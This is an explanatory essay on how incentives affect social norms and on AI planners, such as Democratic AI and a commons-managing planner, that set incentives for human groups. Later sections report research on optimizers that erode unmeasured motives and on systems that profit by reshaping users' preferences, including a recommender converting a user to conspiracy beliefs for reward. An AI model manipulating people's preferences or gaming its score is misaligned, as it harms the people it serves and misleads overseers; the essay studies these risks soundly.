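The British poll tax, a highly unpopular local tax in force from 1990 to 1993, provides the nearest thing to a long-run field test. *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (Besley, Jensen and Persson) uses it to study how social motives affect tax payment. Before the poll tax, about 97% of people paid their local taxes. Evasion then rose to about 15%, according to the summary in *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025). It stayed above its old level until at least 2009, long after the government had gone back to taxing property. Councils where evasion had risen most were still collecting less than others, even after adjusting for many economic and political differences.

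People may have first refused to pay the poll tax because they expected weak enforcement. VoxEU's *Norms of tax compliance*, a summary of research on 364 local authorities, argues that they could not plausibly have expected this under the next tax, so a norm of not paying probably outlived the poll tax. But evasion gradually fell, which looks more like a slow version of what happened in the first town than like what happened in the second. The poll tax was also not an incentive to cooperate, so it shows that a bad policy can weaken a norm for many years, but not that a reward or fine would do so.

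### What people say about enforced climate measures

In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) asked 3,306 people in Germany about five climate measures, such as eating less meat and not driving in city centers. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how much they agreed with doing each one themselves, first if the government strongly recommended it and then if the government enforced it.

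| Keeping the living room at 21°C or below | If voluntary | If enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Agree (3 or 4) | 63% | 25% |
| Fully agree (4) | 43% | 15% |
| Do not agree at all (0) | 11% | 43% |

Agreement with the other four measures also fell under enforcement. The average fall was 52% larger than for five Covid measures, such as wearing a mask. People who described themselves as more altruistic agreed more with voluntary measures and reacted more negatively to enforcement, as the earlier model of one resident predicts.

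The best predictor of a negative reaction to enforcement was the feeling that it restricts one's freedom. People who believed a measure works usually reacted less negatively, and those convinced that masks and travel limits worked agreed with these measures more when they were enforced. But Schmelz and Bowles can't tell whether the belief led to the milder reaction or followed from it. A keen driver who hates the idea of a car ban, for example, may prefer to believe that bans don't work.

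Schmelz and Bowles asked people whether they were "okay with" an action, not whether they would do it or whether they supported the policy. They chose this wording because someone might obey a ban only to avoid a penalty, and resent it. The answers are reasonable evidence about the attitudes behind compliance, but a ban could make people less okay with an action and still lead more of them to do it.

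In earlier rounds of the survey, agreement with voluntary Covid measures accurately predicted how many people later got vaccinated or used a contact-tracing app. This is a stronger reason to trust the answers about voluntary measures than the answers about enforced ones. The survey does not show a change in norms, because it compares responses to two imagined policies at one point in time and does not track how people's expectations of each other change. It also provides no direct evidence about payments.

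Schmelz and Bowles leave open whether governments should use bans. They describe a model in which electric cars become cheaper to own as more people buy them, because charging stations multiply and factories produce at larger scale. This gives the car market a tipping point even if drivers don't conform to one another's choices. A temporary ban on gasoline cars in city centers makes those cars less useful but also weakens green values. If it weakens those values moderately, the ban can push electric cars past the tipping point, and most drivers will keep choosing them after it ends. If it weakens them severely, electric cars will stay dominant only under a permanent ban. The prediction that a temporary ban can have this lasting effect assumes that resentment of the ban doesn't persist after it ends.

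### When incentives teach a norm

Laws can also strengthen norms by changing how people judge one another. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole use the reputation motive from their 2006 model and assume that the most generous people are the first to do a good deed. The pressure to take part then depends on how much more generous participants seem than everyone else.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 5 have a generosity of 1, 20 have 2, 50 have 3, 20 have 4 and 5 have 5.

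| Who takes part | Average generosity of participants | Average generosity of others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| The top 25 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The top 75 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| The top 95 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

If an incentive raises participation from 5 people to 25, taking part becomes less of an honor, so the gap in esteem between those who take part and those who abstain shrinks. This effect is called crowding out. Crowding in occurs when an incentive raises participation from 75 to 95, because abstaining becomes more shameful and the gap grows. Incentives should therefore work less well for rare and admirable acts, such as risking one's life for a stranger, than for ordinary decency, such as not stealing.

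This seems to contradict Hwang and Bowles, whose model implies that incentives do the most harm where most people are civic. The two models differ in what onlookers learn. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, everyone values money equally and people correctly infer what kind of person takes part, so an incentive mainly makes those who still don't take part look worse. This setup also rules out strong crowding out from the start. In Hwang and Bowles's model, the incentive makes contributors look selfish. Bénabou and Tirole's model seems more realistic for a small fine on rare misconduct, since few people would think their neighbors refrain from littering only to save a few dollars. Hwang and Bowles's seems more realistic for paying people for something most of them already did for free.

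People can also learn from an incentive something that only the planner knew. If they think a penalty reflects how harmful an act is, they infer from a heavy one that the act is serious, and those who care about others have more reason to avoid it. If they think it reflects how other people behave, a heavy penalty weakens the norm, as when the tax authority's stiff penalties revealed widespread cheating. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that when incentives are costly, a planner should make them stronger than usual to signal harm and weaker than usual to signal that most people can be trusted.

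Some evidence supports both effects. Roberto Galbiati and colleagues found that when the British government introduced its Covid lockdown, many more people came to believe that most others approved of social distancing. People moved around less, and this was associated more with the change in beliefs than with the weakly enforced rules. In an earlier experiment by Galbiati, Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele, pairs of players did best if both worked hard. When the experimenters imposed a penalty for shirking, it gave players no information about their partners, and they worked harder and expected their partners to do the same. When a well-meaning third party who had seen the previous round chose to impose the penalty, it did give players such information, and those who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and worked less.

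Knowing how common a behavior is isn't enough to predict how a fine will affect it. Most parents at the Haifa day cares were punctual, so under the honor and stigma model alone, a small fine should have strengthened the norm, but lateness doubled. Parents may have inferred from the fine that lateness was common or did little harm, and either inference could have outweighed the added stigma.

What people learn from an incentive may also affect acts that it does not reward. In another version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, the government can pay or fine people for some acts, such as paying taxes, while others, such as helping a neighbor, depend entirely on reputation. Heavy tax penalties increase tax payments but also lead people to infer that others are generally selfish. Where helping is common, this reduces the shame of not helping, so fewer people help. This is a theoretical prediction,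 but even a large decline in helping would not appear in tax records.

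## AI systems that set incentives for human groups

The planners in Bénabou and Tirole's models work out how people will interpret an incentive before choosing it. An AI system that adjusts incentives to raise a score can do so without working this out. Several research teams now use neural networks for mechanism design, which is economists' term for designing incentives and similar rules. Only a few of the resulting systems have set incentives for real people.

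### A rule tuned to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) presents Democratic AI, the first clear case of an AI system tuned to win people's votes. The study uses the public goods game described earlier, in which the common fund grows by a factor of 1.6, but one of the four players may be richer than the others. The planner decides how to divide the fund. Suppose the rich player receives 10 coins each round and the other three receive 4 each. The table shows how many coins players would have at the end of a round under three rules that people had already devised.

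| Rule for dividing the fund | Everyone gives everything | Only the rich player gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Rich 8.8, others 8.8 | Rich 14.8, others 4.8 |
| Payment by contribution | Rich 16, others 6.4 | Rich 10, others 6.4 |
| Payment by share of endowment given | Rich 8.8, others 8.8 | Rich 10, others 6.4 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal division rewards free riding. Payment by contribution returns 1.6 coins for each coin given, so even a selfish player should give everything, but the rich player ends up with two and a half times as much as the others. Payment by share of endowment pays a poor player who gives all 4 coins the same as a rich player who gives all 10. Everyone ends up equal if they all give everything, but the rich player can do better by keeping the 10 coins. In the experiment, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while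 the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

To look for something better, Koster and colleagues first collected about 4,000 records of people playing pilot versions of the game and used them to train the virtual players. Each virtual player received everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts as input, and learned to predict how much one particular person would contribute next. It had a memory, so its predictions could depend on earlier events in the game.

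The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid them from the fund, relative to their endowment. The researchers turned this into a formula under which a virtual player would vote for a rule about 80% of the time if it paid them a full endowment more than the other rule over ten rounds. The formula doesn't count any coins the player kept.

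A second neural network then learned to be the planner. It divided the fund in simulated games, and the virtual players voted between its rule and payment by share of endowment. The latter had beaten every other human-designed rule in a simulated tournament. After each batch of about a thousand games, the training procedure adjusted the network to win more votes, making 10,000 adjustments in all. The researchers tested the result on new people, added those people's games to the data and repeated the process.

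The final rule, like its strongest rival, pays people mainly according to the share of their endowment they give. But it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half, which makes it an incentive in the ordinary sense, with a heavy penalty for free riding.

New participants played ten rounds under the AI-designed rule and ten under a rival rule, with the order varied between groups. They then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for more money.

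| Rival | Votes for the AI-designed rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Payment by contribution | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Payment by share of endowment | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on rational players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |

The AI-designed rule had a small lead over its strongest human-designed rival, but no lead in the most unequal groups, where it got 47.4% of the votes.

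To test whether imitating people helped, the researchers trained another planner (last row) on simulated players who learned only to increase their own earnings. In unequal groups, its rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. When real people played, the rich ones soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. When everyone had the same endowment, however, the two rules were about equally popular, so self-interest may explain people's behavior fairly well in that case.

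The AI-designed rule also won more votes than human planners. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. When 244 new people tried both approaches, 62.4% voted for the AI-designed rule. The human planners had given less weight than the rule did to how much each player contributed.

These votes are good evidence that people preferred the rule after trying it, at least among the British and American online participants. They don't show how willing anyone would be to give without the rule. Large contributions don't show this either, because a rule that makes free riding expensive can lead even selfish players to contribute a lot.

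### A planner tuned to raise earnings

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave their planner a different goal and had it manage a common resource that people can use up. Each game starts with a pool of 200 units. In every round, the planner offers some of the pool to each of four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. The pool can last forever if players keep 29% of what they receive, because 71 units returned out of 100 grow back to about 100.

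This planner's score was the total that all players kept over the whole game, so it didn't depend on their approval. As before, the researchers trained the planner on virtual players and then tested it on 640 people in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Games lasted up to 40 rounds.

| How the planner divided the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
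|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% |
| Half equally, half in proportion to returns | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to returns in the last round | 60% | None |
| By the AI planner's choices | 65% | Over half of those that lasted |

Players under the AI planner kept about 150% more in total than those under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. They also shared it more equally, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything.

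The proportional rule fails because a player who returns nothing is offered nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return and is out of the game for good. The AI planner also stopped making offers to players who kept everything, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer to bring them back. It was strictest when the pool was low and divided the units more equally when the pool was full.

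Players who received a generous offer may have returned more out of gratitude, like workers who reciprocate high wages in the gift-exchange game. But purely selfish players would also return something, to avoid being excluded again. Koster and colleagues found that offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, and they think the planner was coaxing people into cooperating. But part of that relationship is automatic, because nobody can return more than they receive.

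The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It divides a fraction *w* of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned in the last round, where

*w* = (pool ÷ 200)²².

When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. With 180 units left, *w* is about 0.1, and at 150 it is almost zero. In a new experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI planner, and their earnings were more equal. A second AI planner, retrained on more data, later produced higher total earnings than the rule, but again less equal ones.

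Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. Some of this preference may be for the explanation that came with it, because the instructions described how the simple rule worked but said only that the AI planner aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Still, the planner that earned people the most was not the one they approved of most, so tuning a system for ratings could lead to different rules than tuning it for earnings.

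### What the experiments could not show

Neither study included a withdrawal test, which would remove the incentive and compare later behavior with that of a group that never had it. In the published version of Democratic AI, players knew the planner as the "referee". Every session began with ten rounds of equal division and no referee. Players then completed ten rounds under each of two referees, voted, and played four more rounds under one of the two, so no group went back to playing without a referee.

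Some groups played under the AI-designed rule first and equal division second. Under equal division, they faced the same payoffs as in the opening rounds, because the second referee took no action. If the AI-designed rule had made them less willing to give, they might have contributed less under equal division than groups who played the two rules in the opposite order. The comparison would be imperfect, since they had also played ten more rounds by then, and contributions under equal division tend to fall with experience. The article does not report this comparison, but Koster and colleagues have published the data, so someone could make it.

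After the vote in Democratic AI, Koster and colleagues used questionnaires to ask players which referee was fairer, more lenient, more predictable and better at encouraging collaboration, and which would leave people better off. They did not ask players why they had contributed.

The study of the common resource followed people for longer. In its last experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. This is some evidence that cooperation does not decline quickly while the planner is in charge. But the planner was in charge throughout, and earnings could also have risen if people were cooperating mainly to avoid exclusion.

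Virtual players have a more basic limitation, although they predict behavior within a game well. In the study of the common resource, simulated games closely matched real ones in total earnings, inequality, how long the pool lasted and how many players stayed active. The simulations also correctly predicted that the simple rule would do well, although the virtual players' training data contained no games played under it.

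However, the virtual players imitate people as they were when the researchers collected the data. A virtual player can become less cooperative during a game, because its memory tracks what has happened so far, but it starts the next game exactly as it started the last one. Real people may leave a game trusting others less or expecting to be paid for helping. The simulation can't represent these changes, so they can't affect the planner's score.

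Collecting new data helps only in part. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe a circular problem. Researchers need good models of people to find a good rule, but to train those models they need people who have already played under that rule. One answer is a method called HCMD-zero, which starts with a random rule, trains virtual players on people's responses to it, uses them to find a better rule, tests that rule on a new group of people, and repeats the cycle. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule more popular than strong ones devised by researchers.

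But each cycle used new people. The Democratic AI team kept lists to stop former participants from joining again, which is sensible when the aim is to compare rules fairly. Virtual players trained on such data learn how newcomers respond during their first half hour under a rule. Training them to predict how people change after a year would require data on people who had spent a year under the rule.

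Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that imitation will miss cases where a whole group moves from one stable pattern to another. Their example is the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. The second town in the previous section shifted in a similar way. Virtual residents trained on its first few periods would have had data showing a small decline in civic behavior but no sign of a tipping point ahead.

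### Switching off a planner among artificial learners

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), an early study, did remove its planner, but its players were simple artificial learners rather than people. Pairs of them played three games in which each could cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner earns more by defecting whatever the other one does. In Chicken, it earns more by defecting against a cooperator but by cooperating with a defector. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is best as long as the other player cooperates too.

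The planner could add rewards and punishments, which it chose by calculating how they would change what the learners did next. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers switched it off and let the learners play another 4,000.

| Chance that both cooperate | Never had a planner | With the planner | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
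| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The payoffs explain these results. Once both learners cooperate in Stag Hunt, neither gains by defecting, so the planner is no longer needed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting becomes the better choice again as soon as the planner is gone. The average result for Chicken falls between the two, but its ten runs differed widely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner at first rewarded cooperation. As defection became rare, punishing the few remaining defections required smaller payments than rewarding cooperation, so the planner switched to punishment and its payments fell toward zero. Cooperation still depended on the threat of punishment, which the planner hardly ever had to carry out. Someone looking only at the payments might have missed this and concluded that cooperation no longer depended on the planner.

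These results are weak evidence about human motives. Each learner consists of a single number, its tendency to cooperate, which it adjusts in whatever direction earns more. It has no concern for its partner or opinion of the planner that an incentive could crowd out, so the collapse in the Prisoner's Dilemma was not a loss of goodwill.

The study is more useful as a warning about interpreting human experiments. People who care only about their own earnings could behave as these learners did. If cooperation continues after an incentive ends, we need to know whether cooperating had become profitable without the incentive, as in Stag Hunt, before concluding that people's motives survived.

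### Planners built on language models

In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues judged that research on AI-designed mechanisms was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. As an example of what can go wrong when simulated people are used in place of real ones, they cited the AI Economist, a system that learned to set taxes for simulated workers in a video game. In the original study, it set rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people with lower incomes, which real voters would be unlikely to accept.

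Much of the newer work still relies on simulation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the common resource problem to large networks where each player belongs to several overlapping pools. Equal division drove cooperation close to zero, and proportional division kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, and the researchers reduced the planner to simpler rules. But the players update their strategies with a fixed formula based on payoffs, which Oin and colleagues contrast with the earlier commons study's use of data from real people.

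Other researchers have replaced both the planner and the players with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one model proposes tax brackets for simulated workers, each played by a model with an invented biography. *TaxAgent* (2025) also tests a language model as a tax planner in a simulated economy. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a language model acts as a manager who sees what each player contributes. It has separate budgets for rewards and punishments, and each unit it spends raises or lowers a player's earnings by three units.

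Some of these systems design more than payments. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), language models write hospital policies as short programs, which are scored by how well they work when simulated providers try to exploit them. People can read the winning programs. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an automated researcher adjusts the instructions and feedback given to another AI system so that the strategies it writes for artificial players raise a chosen measure of welfare. *CoopEval* (2026) comes closest to Democratic AI, because players in one of its tasks use approval voting to choose a mediator that can act for them. However, language models both propose the mediators and cast the votes.

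A language model might be a better stand-in for a person than the older virtual players, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about resentment, pride and fairness. However, it may not reproduce these reactions in a new situation. *General Social Agents* (2025) tested such stand-ins on three-player games with payoffs that had not appeared in any public dataset its authors knew of, and fixed the details before collecting human data. The best stand-ins' predictions of the share of people who would choose each option were off by about 0.21 on average. This error was about 21% smaller than an unmodified model's, but it is still large, given that people split fairly evenly between the two options in most of the games.

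*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) applies the idea to public goods games. It builds 3,691 profiles of participants from 366 games, each with a different design, and uses them to simulate games with other designs. This addresses one weakness of the older virtual players, which were based on a narrower range of rules. The main test is whether simulated groups earn as much as human groups. Even if their earnings matched perfectly, the simulation might not capture why people contribute, so it might not predict how people would behave after an incentive ended.

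Experiments on people are still rare. Bai, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Endogenous AI-tocracy*, registered two. One compares cooperation in a public goods game with and without an AI system that gives players social scores. The other studies whether people choose to have such a system in their group. The researchers would have to take the scores away to find out whether scoring also changes how people treat each other without it.

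## Why an optimizer may erode motives it does not measure

An AI planner could weaken people's motives without anyone intending it, if the damage never reaches its score or reaches it too late. The argument has four premises:

1. The score counts what people do, not why they do it.
2. Incentives raise the score at once.
3. Incentives also weaken motives, but slowly.
4. The planner's horizon (how far ahead it counts its score) or the simulator it trains on leaves out this slow loss.

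If all four are true, the planner will use stronger incentives than it would if it counted the later loss. It may eventually do worse by its own score than a planner that used no incentives.

### How well the premises hold up

The existing systems score behavior, since Democratic AI learned from votes and the common-resource planner learned from total earnings. The averages from Balliet and colleagues are good evidence that incentives usually raise cooperation quickly.

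Some incentives backfire immediately, but a planner that learns by trial and error will drop them when its score falls, even if it has no theory of crowding out. The argument is therefore mainly about endogenous preferences, which change lastingly, and less about state-dependent ones, whose effects show up in the score right away.

The earlier example of the village path shows the one exception. There, any subsidy, whatever its size, removed 3 units of motivation, so a subsidy of 3 produced the same 14 hours of work as no subsidy. A planner that starts at 3 and adjusts in small steps will find that paying a little less reduces the hours, so it may never discover that paying nothing would also produce 14 hours.

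The evidence that incentives cause lasting harm is mixed. In St. Gallen, employers who had used incentives offered lower wages after the incentives ended. In a 2008 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but helped 40% less after receiving a toy for it. But payments for conservation and vaccination left no detectable harm after they ended. None of these studies measured motives over months of continuous incentives, so it is an assumption that the loss is slow.

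The virtual players in the existing experiments do not simulate slow changes from one game to the next. Chatbot training may have a similar gap. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, says that developers train chatbots on signals about the next reply and rarely measure longer-term outcomes, because these are hard to turn into training signals. But a planner that managed incentives in one city for years could take later results into account, so this premise need not hold for future systems.

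Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, saying that developers usually train AI systems as if the world will not respond to them. Developers can update a model in days, while skills, laws and norms change over weeks, months or years. The harder a system exploits a pattern in people's past behavior, the faster people adapt in ways that end the pattern. This argument gives a reason to expect trouble but does not measure it.

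### An illustration with two variables

An invented example shows how the premises could combine. Let *s* be the strength of an incentive and *m* the strength of people's motive to cooperate without it. In each round,

cooperation = *s* + *m*

score = *s* + *m* − 0.1*s*²

where 0.1*s*² is the cost of the incentive. The motive starts at 10, and after each round it changes by

−0.005*sm* + 0.005(10 − *m*).

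The first term is erosion, which is faster when the incentive is stronger and when more motive remains. The second is recovery toward 10. With no incentive, the motive and the score both stay at 10.

A short-sighted planner maximizes the current round's score. Each extra unit of incentive adds one unit of cooperation but costs more than the last, so the planner stops at *s* = 5, where the added cost equals the added cooperation. This raises the first round's score from 10 to 12.5, and the planner makes the same choice in every later round.

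| Round | Motive | Cooperation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| 13 | 7.4 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| 41 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Long run | 1.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

The score averages about 11.5 over the first 10 rounds, compared with 10 for no incentive. It is below 10 from the thirteenth round on, but the early gains keep the running total ahead until round 26. If each round is a week, a six-month trial would therefore favor the incentive. Someone who looked only at cooperation would be satisfied even longer, since cooperation stays above 10 until round 31.

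If the planner removes the incentive after 40 rounds, cooperation drops to about 4.1. The motive then takes about 138 rounds to regain half of what it has lost.

With a constant incentive, the motive eventually settles at 10/(1 + *s*), so the long-run score is

*s* + 10/(1 + *s*) − 0.1*s*².

This is 10 with no incentive, 5.9 with an incentive of 1 and 4.2 with an incentive of 5. It falls steadily as *s* rises, so the best constant incentive in the long run is zero.

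These results depend on the rate of erosion, which is invented. If incentives eroded the motive one-fifteenth as fast, an incentive of 5 would break even in the long run, and at any slower rate it would be worth using. The illustration shows that the four premises can produce a large loss, but it doesn't show that a real planner would cause one.

A planner that counts every simulated round can still miss the loss if the simulator resets players' motives between games. Suppose the planner trains on simulated games of 10 rounds, and the players begin each game with a motive of 10. The simulator will predict an average score of 11.5 for every game. But when real people play repeatedly, their motives stay weakened from one game to the next, and by the fifth game their average score is only 6.3.

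### How an incentive comes to look necessary

Suppose the researchers notice this gap and retrain the simulator on the fifth game. The new simulated players begin with a motive of 4.1. Over 10 rounds, they average 6.3 with the incentive and 4.3 without it. The retrained simulator is accurate, and the planner correctly predicts that removing the incentive would lower its score, but people need the incentive only because the planner has used it for so long.

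A trial with real people would give the same result. For 34 rounds after the planner removes the incentive, the score is lower than if the incentive had stayed. Only then has the motive recovered enough to make up the difference. Any shorter trial would show that removal was worse in every round, so the incentive, though easy to introduce, is hard to remove.

In this illustration, the incentive stays at 5 because a weaker motive doesn't change how well the incentive works. But the incentive rises if the planner has to meet a target. Suppose a city requires cooperation to stay at 15, its first-round level. The planner then has to replace each unit of lost motive with a unit of incentive, and the stronger incentive erodes the motive faster. The incentive doubles from 5 to 10 in about 20 rounds and approaches 14.3, while the motive falls to about 0.7. Cooperation stays at 15 throughout, so the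 city's reports would show complete success unless they included the rising incentive.

Human planners can also keep using an incentive that works against them. Most of Fehr and Rockenbach's investors kept threatening fines after seeing evidence that this cost them money. An AI planner would be less likely to repeat that mistake, because the threat lowered earnings immediately. The ratchet is harder to escape because keeping the incentive looks better in every short-term comparison.

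### Neglecting motives and changing what people approve of

The planner in the illustration gains nothing from weakening people's motives, but it also has no reason to protect them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them.

Krueger and colleagues focus mainly on the more active danger that a system benefits from changing people. A system that predicts what users will click can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. Training it to maximize only its immediate score should keep it from learning the second method, but the researchers found that this protection is fragile.

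In one test, a learner played a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its immediate reward but lowered its later reward, so a short-sighted learner should defect, and ordinary learners generally did. The researchers then added an outer training loop, which ran several learners at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This could produce high rates of cooperation, because the loop favored learners whose earlier choices had led to higher rewards. In a simulated news service, the same kind of loop made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

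Moving the learners between copies of their environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service. A company could create such a loop without noticing if it trained short-sighted planners but each year kept the one with the best annual results. It would then be selecting planners for their long-term effects, including effects on people.

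Suppose people rate a planner's rule out of 10 every week. They would give a rule without payments a 6 each time. They would give a rule with payments a 4 for the first 20 weeks and an 8 after that, because by then they would see helping as a job. After 30 weeks, the ratings would total 180 for the unpaid rule and 160 for the paid one, but after a year they would total 312 and 336. A planner that counts a whole year of approval would therefore choose payment, only because payment changes what people approve of.

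*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models such cases by letting a person's standards of evaluation change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates this, so the system loses 100 points, but he becomes a believer and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him more. Over three or more steps, the system earns the highest total score, judged by Bob's opinion at each moment, by converting him.

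They also prove a more general result for a simple setting in which a person can change once and never change back. If the system can earn a higher average score after the change than it could if the person never changed, then its best policy over a long enough horizon is to influence the person. The proof assumes that the system can cause this change and doesn't show that real people are so easy to change.

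More recent work extends this concern to systems that learn from people's choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a platform that repeatedly retrains on the outputs its users pick, while exposure to those outputs changes what the users like. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) raises the possibility that language models optimized for an audience's approval will shape the preferences the audience judges them by. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalized assistants target a user's current preferences, and so don't account for changes in the user or in society.

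### Would a longer horizon protect motives?

A far-sighted planner has a reason to preserve motives if they affect its own future scores. This is the best reply to the argument, and it is partly right. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns clicks today but makes users trust a recommender less tomorrow, so only a short-sighted system would use it. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A planner that counted the long run would also choose no incentive in the two-variable illustration.

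However, the planner needs information about the long run to plan for it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that past data can't show how people will respond to a system that has never existed, and that people may also change their behavior because they know the system is predicting it. The point about data seems too strong as a general rule. A government could run a planner in a few towns for several years before using it everywhere, which would provide data from people who had lived with one. But such trials are slow and expensive, and developers who release a new version every few months would be reluctant to wait for them.

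Another approach predicts later outcomes from earlier signs. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a model to predict several kinds of user behavior at several future times, instead of one immediate reaction. This makes it easier to tell when a system is gaming the measure. It would help with motives only if some early behavior reliably predicted their loss.

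A long horizon also stops protecting motives shortly before it ends. If the illustration stops at a date the planner knows, a planner that maximizes its total score should start using incentives roughly 24 rounds before the end, because the motives it destroys then have little time left to affect the score. A contractor who runs a city's incentives for five years has the same reason to be careless about motives in the final months.

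The larger problem is that a longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so. It would discourage the neglect that leads to clickbait, but could encourage the kind of influence that converted Bob. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the system would score higher with people as they are or after changing them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

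### Stronger motives and dissatisfied voters

Incentives can also strengthen motives, as the small fine seems to have done among the Colombian villagers Cardenas studied. An incentive that does this quickly raises the planner's score, so the planner will favor it even though it does not measure motives. An optimizer could therefore be better than a human planner at finding incentives that people respond to with goodwill.

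If an incentive improves motives slowly, a short-sighted planner will miss the improvement just as it misses slow erosion, and will use the incentive too little. The first two premises and the last one therefore show only that the planner will ignore slow changes in motives. Whether it overuses or underuses an incentive depends on whether that incentive erodes or improves motives.

Another reply is that people will notice what is happening and vote against it. Trivedi and colleagues expect people to resist, evade or abandon arrangements they no longer accept as legitimate. *Moloch's Bargain* suggests that real users might penalize made-up claims that its simulated audience accepted, because real users know things from outside the conversation. People who remember how their town used to work might similarly object to a system of payments.

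But this check is weak against slow erosion, because voters usually compare the options in front of them. After 40 rounds of the illustration, the incentive produces a score of 6.6 and removing it would produce 4.1, so even well-informed voters might keep it. To choose removal, they would need to know that the score had once been 10 and accept a bad period while their motives recovered. People who joined the group later would not remember the higher score.

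Voters who object would also need the option of no incentive. If their only choice is between two planners who both pay people, their votes will select the more popular payments, and dissatisfaction with payment itself will not affect the result.

### Planners who allow for crowding out

A planner who understands crowding out does not always use fewer incentives than one who doesn't. *Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) compares a naive planner, who assumes that incentives and people's values act independently (separability), with a sophisticated one, who knows how strongly a subsidy crowds out those values.

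In their first case, the planner wants a certain share of citizens to complete a certain amount of first-aid training, at the lowest cost. Each unit of subsidy changes the strength of people's values by λ, so its total effect on their willingness to train is 1 + λ. If the last person needed to reach the target is short of motivation by some amount, the required subsidy is

shortfall ÷ (1 + λ).

With an invented shortfall of 6, the naive planner always offers 6, while the sophisticated planner's offer depends on λ.

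| Effect on values (λ) | Total effect of each unit | Sophisticated planner's subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 30 |
| −1 or below | Zero or negative | None |

Crowding out makes the incentive less effective, so the sophisticated planner uses more of it, until it stops working at all and the planner gives up. This planner behaves like the one with a cooperation target of 15, except that here the motives recover as soon as the subsidy ends.

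In a second case, the planner has no target and tries to maximize citizens' total well-being, including the satisfaction they get from acting on their values. Bowles and Hwang simulated a community of 10,000 people in which each additional contribution is worth less than the last. Without crowding out, the best subsidy was 0.671 and each person contributed 0.215. With crowding out (λ = −0.9), the best subsidy rose to 0.769, although each person contributed only 0.024. Because contributions were scarcer, each one was worth more, which justified the higher subsidy. When every contribution was worth the same amount, crowding out lowered the best subsidy.

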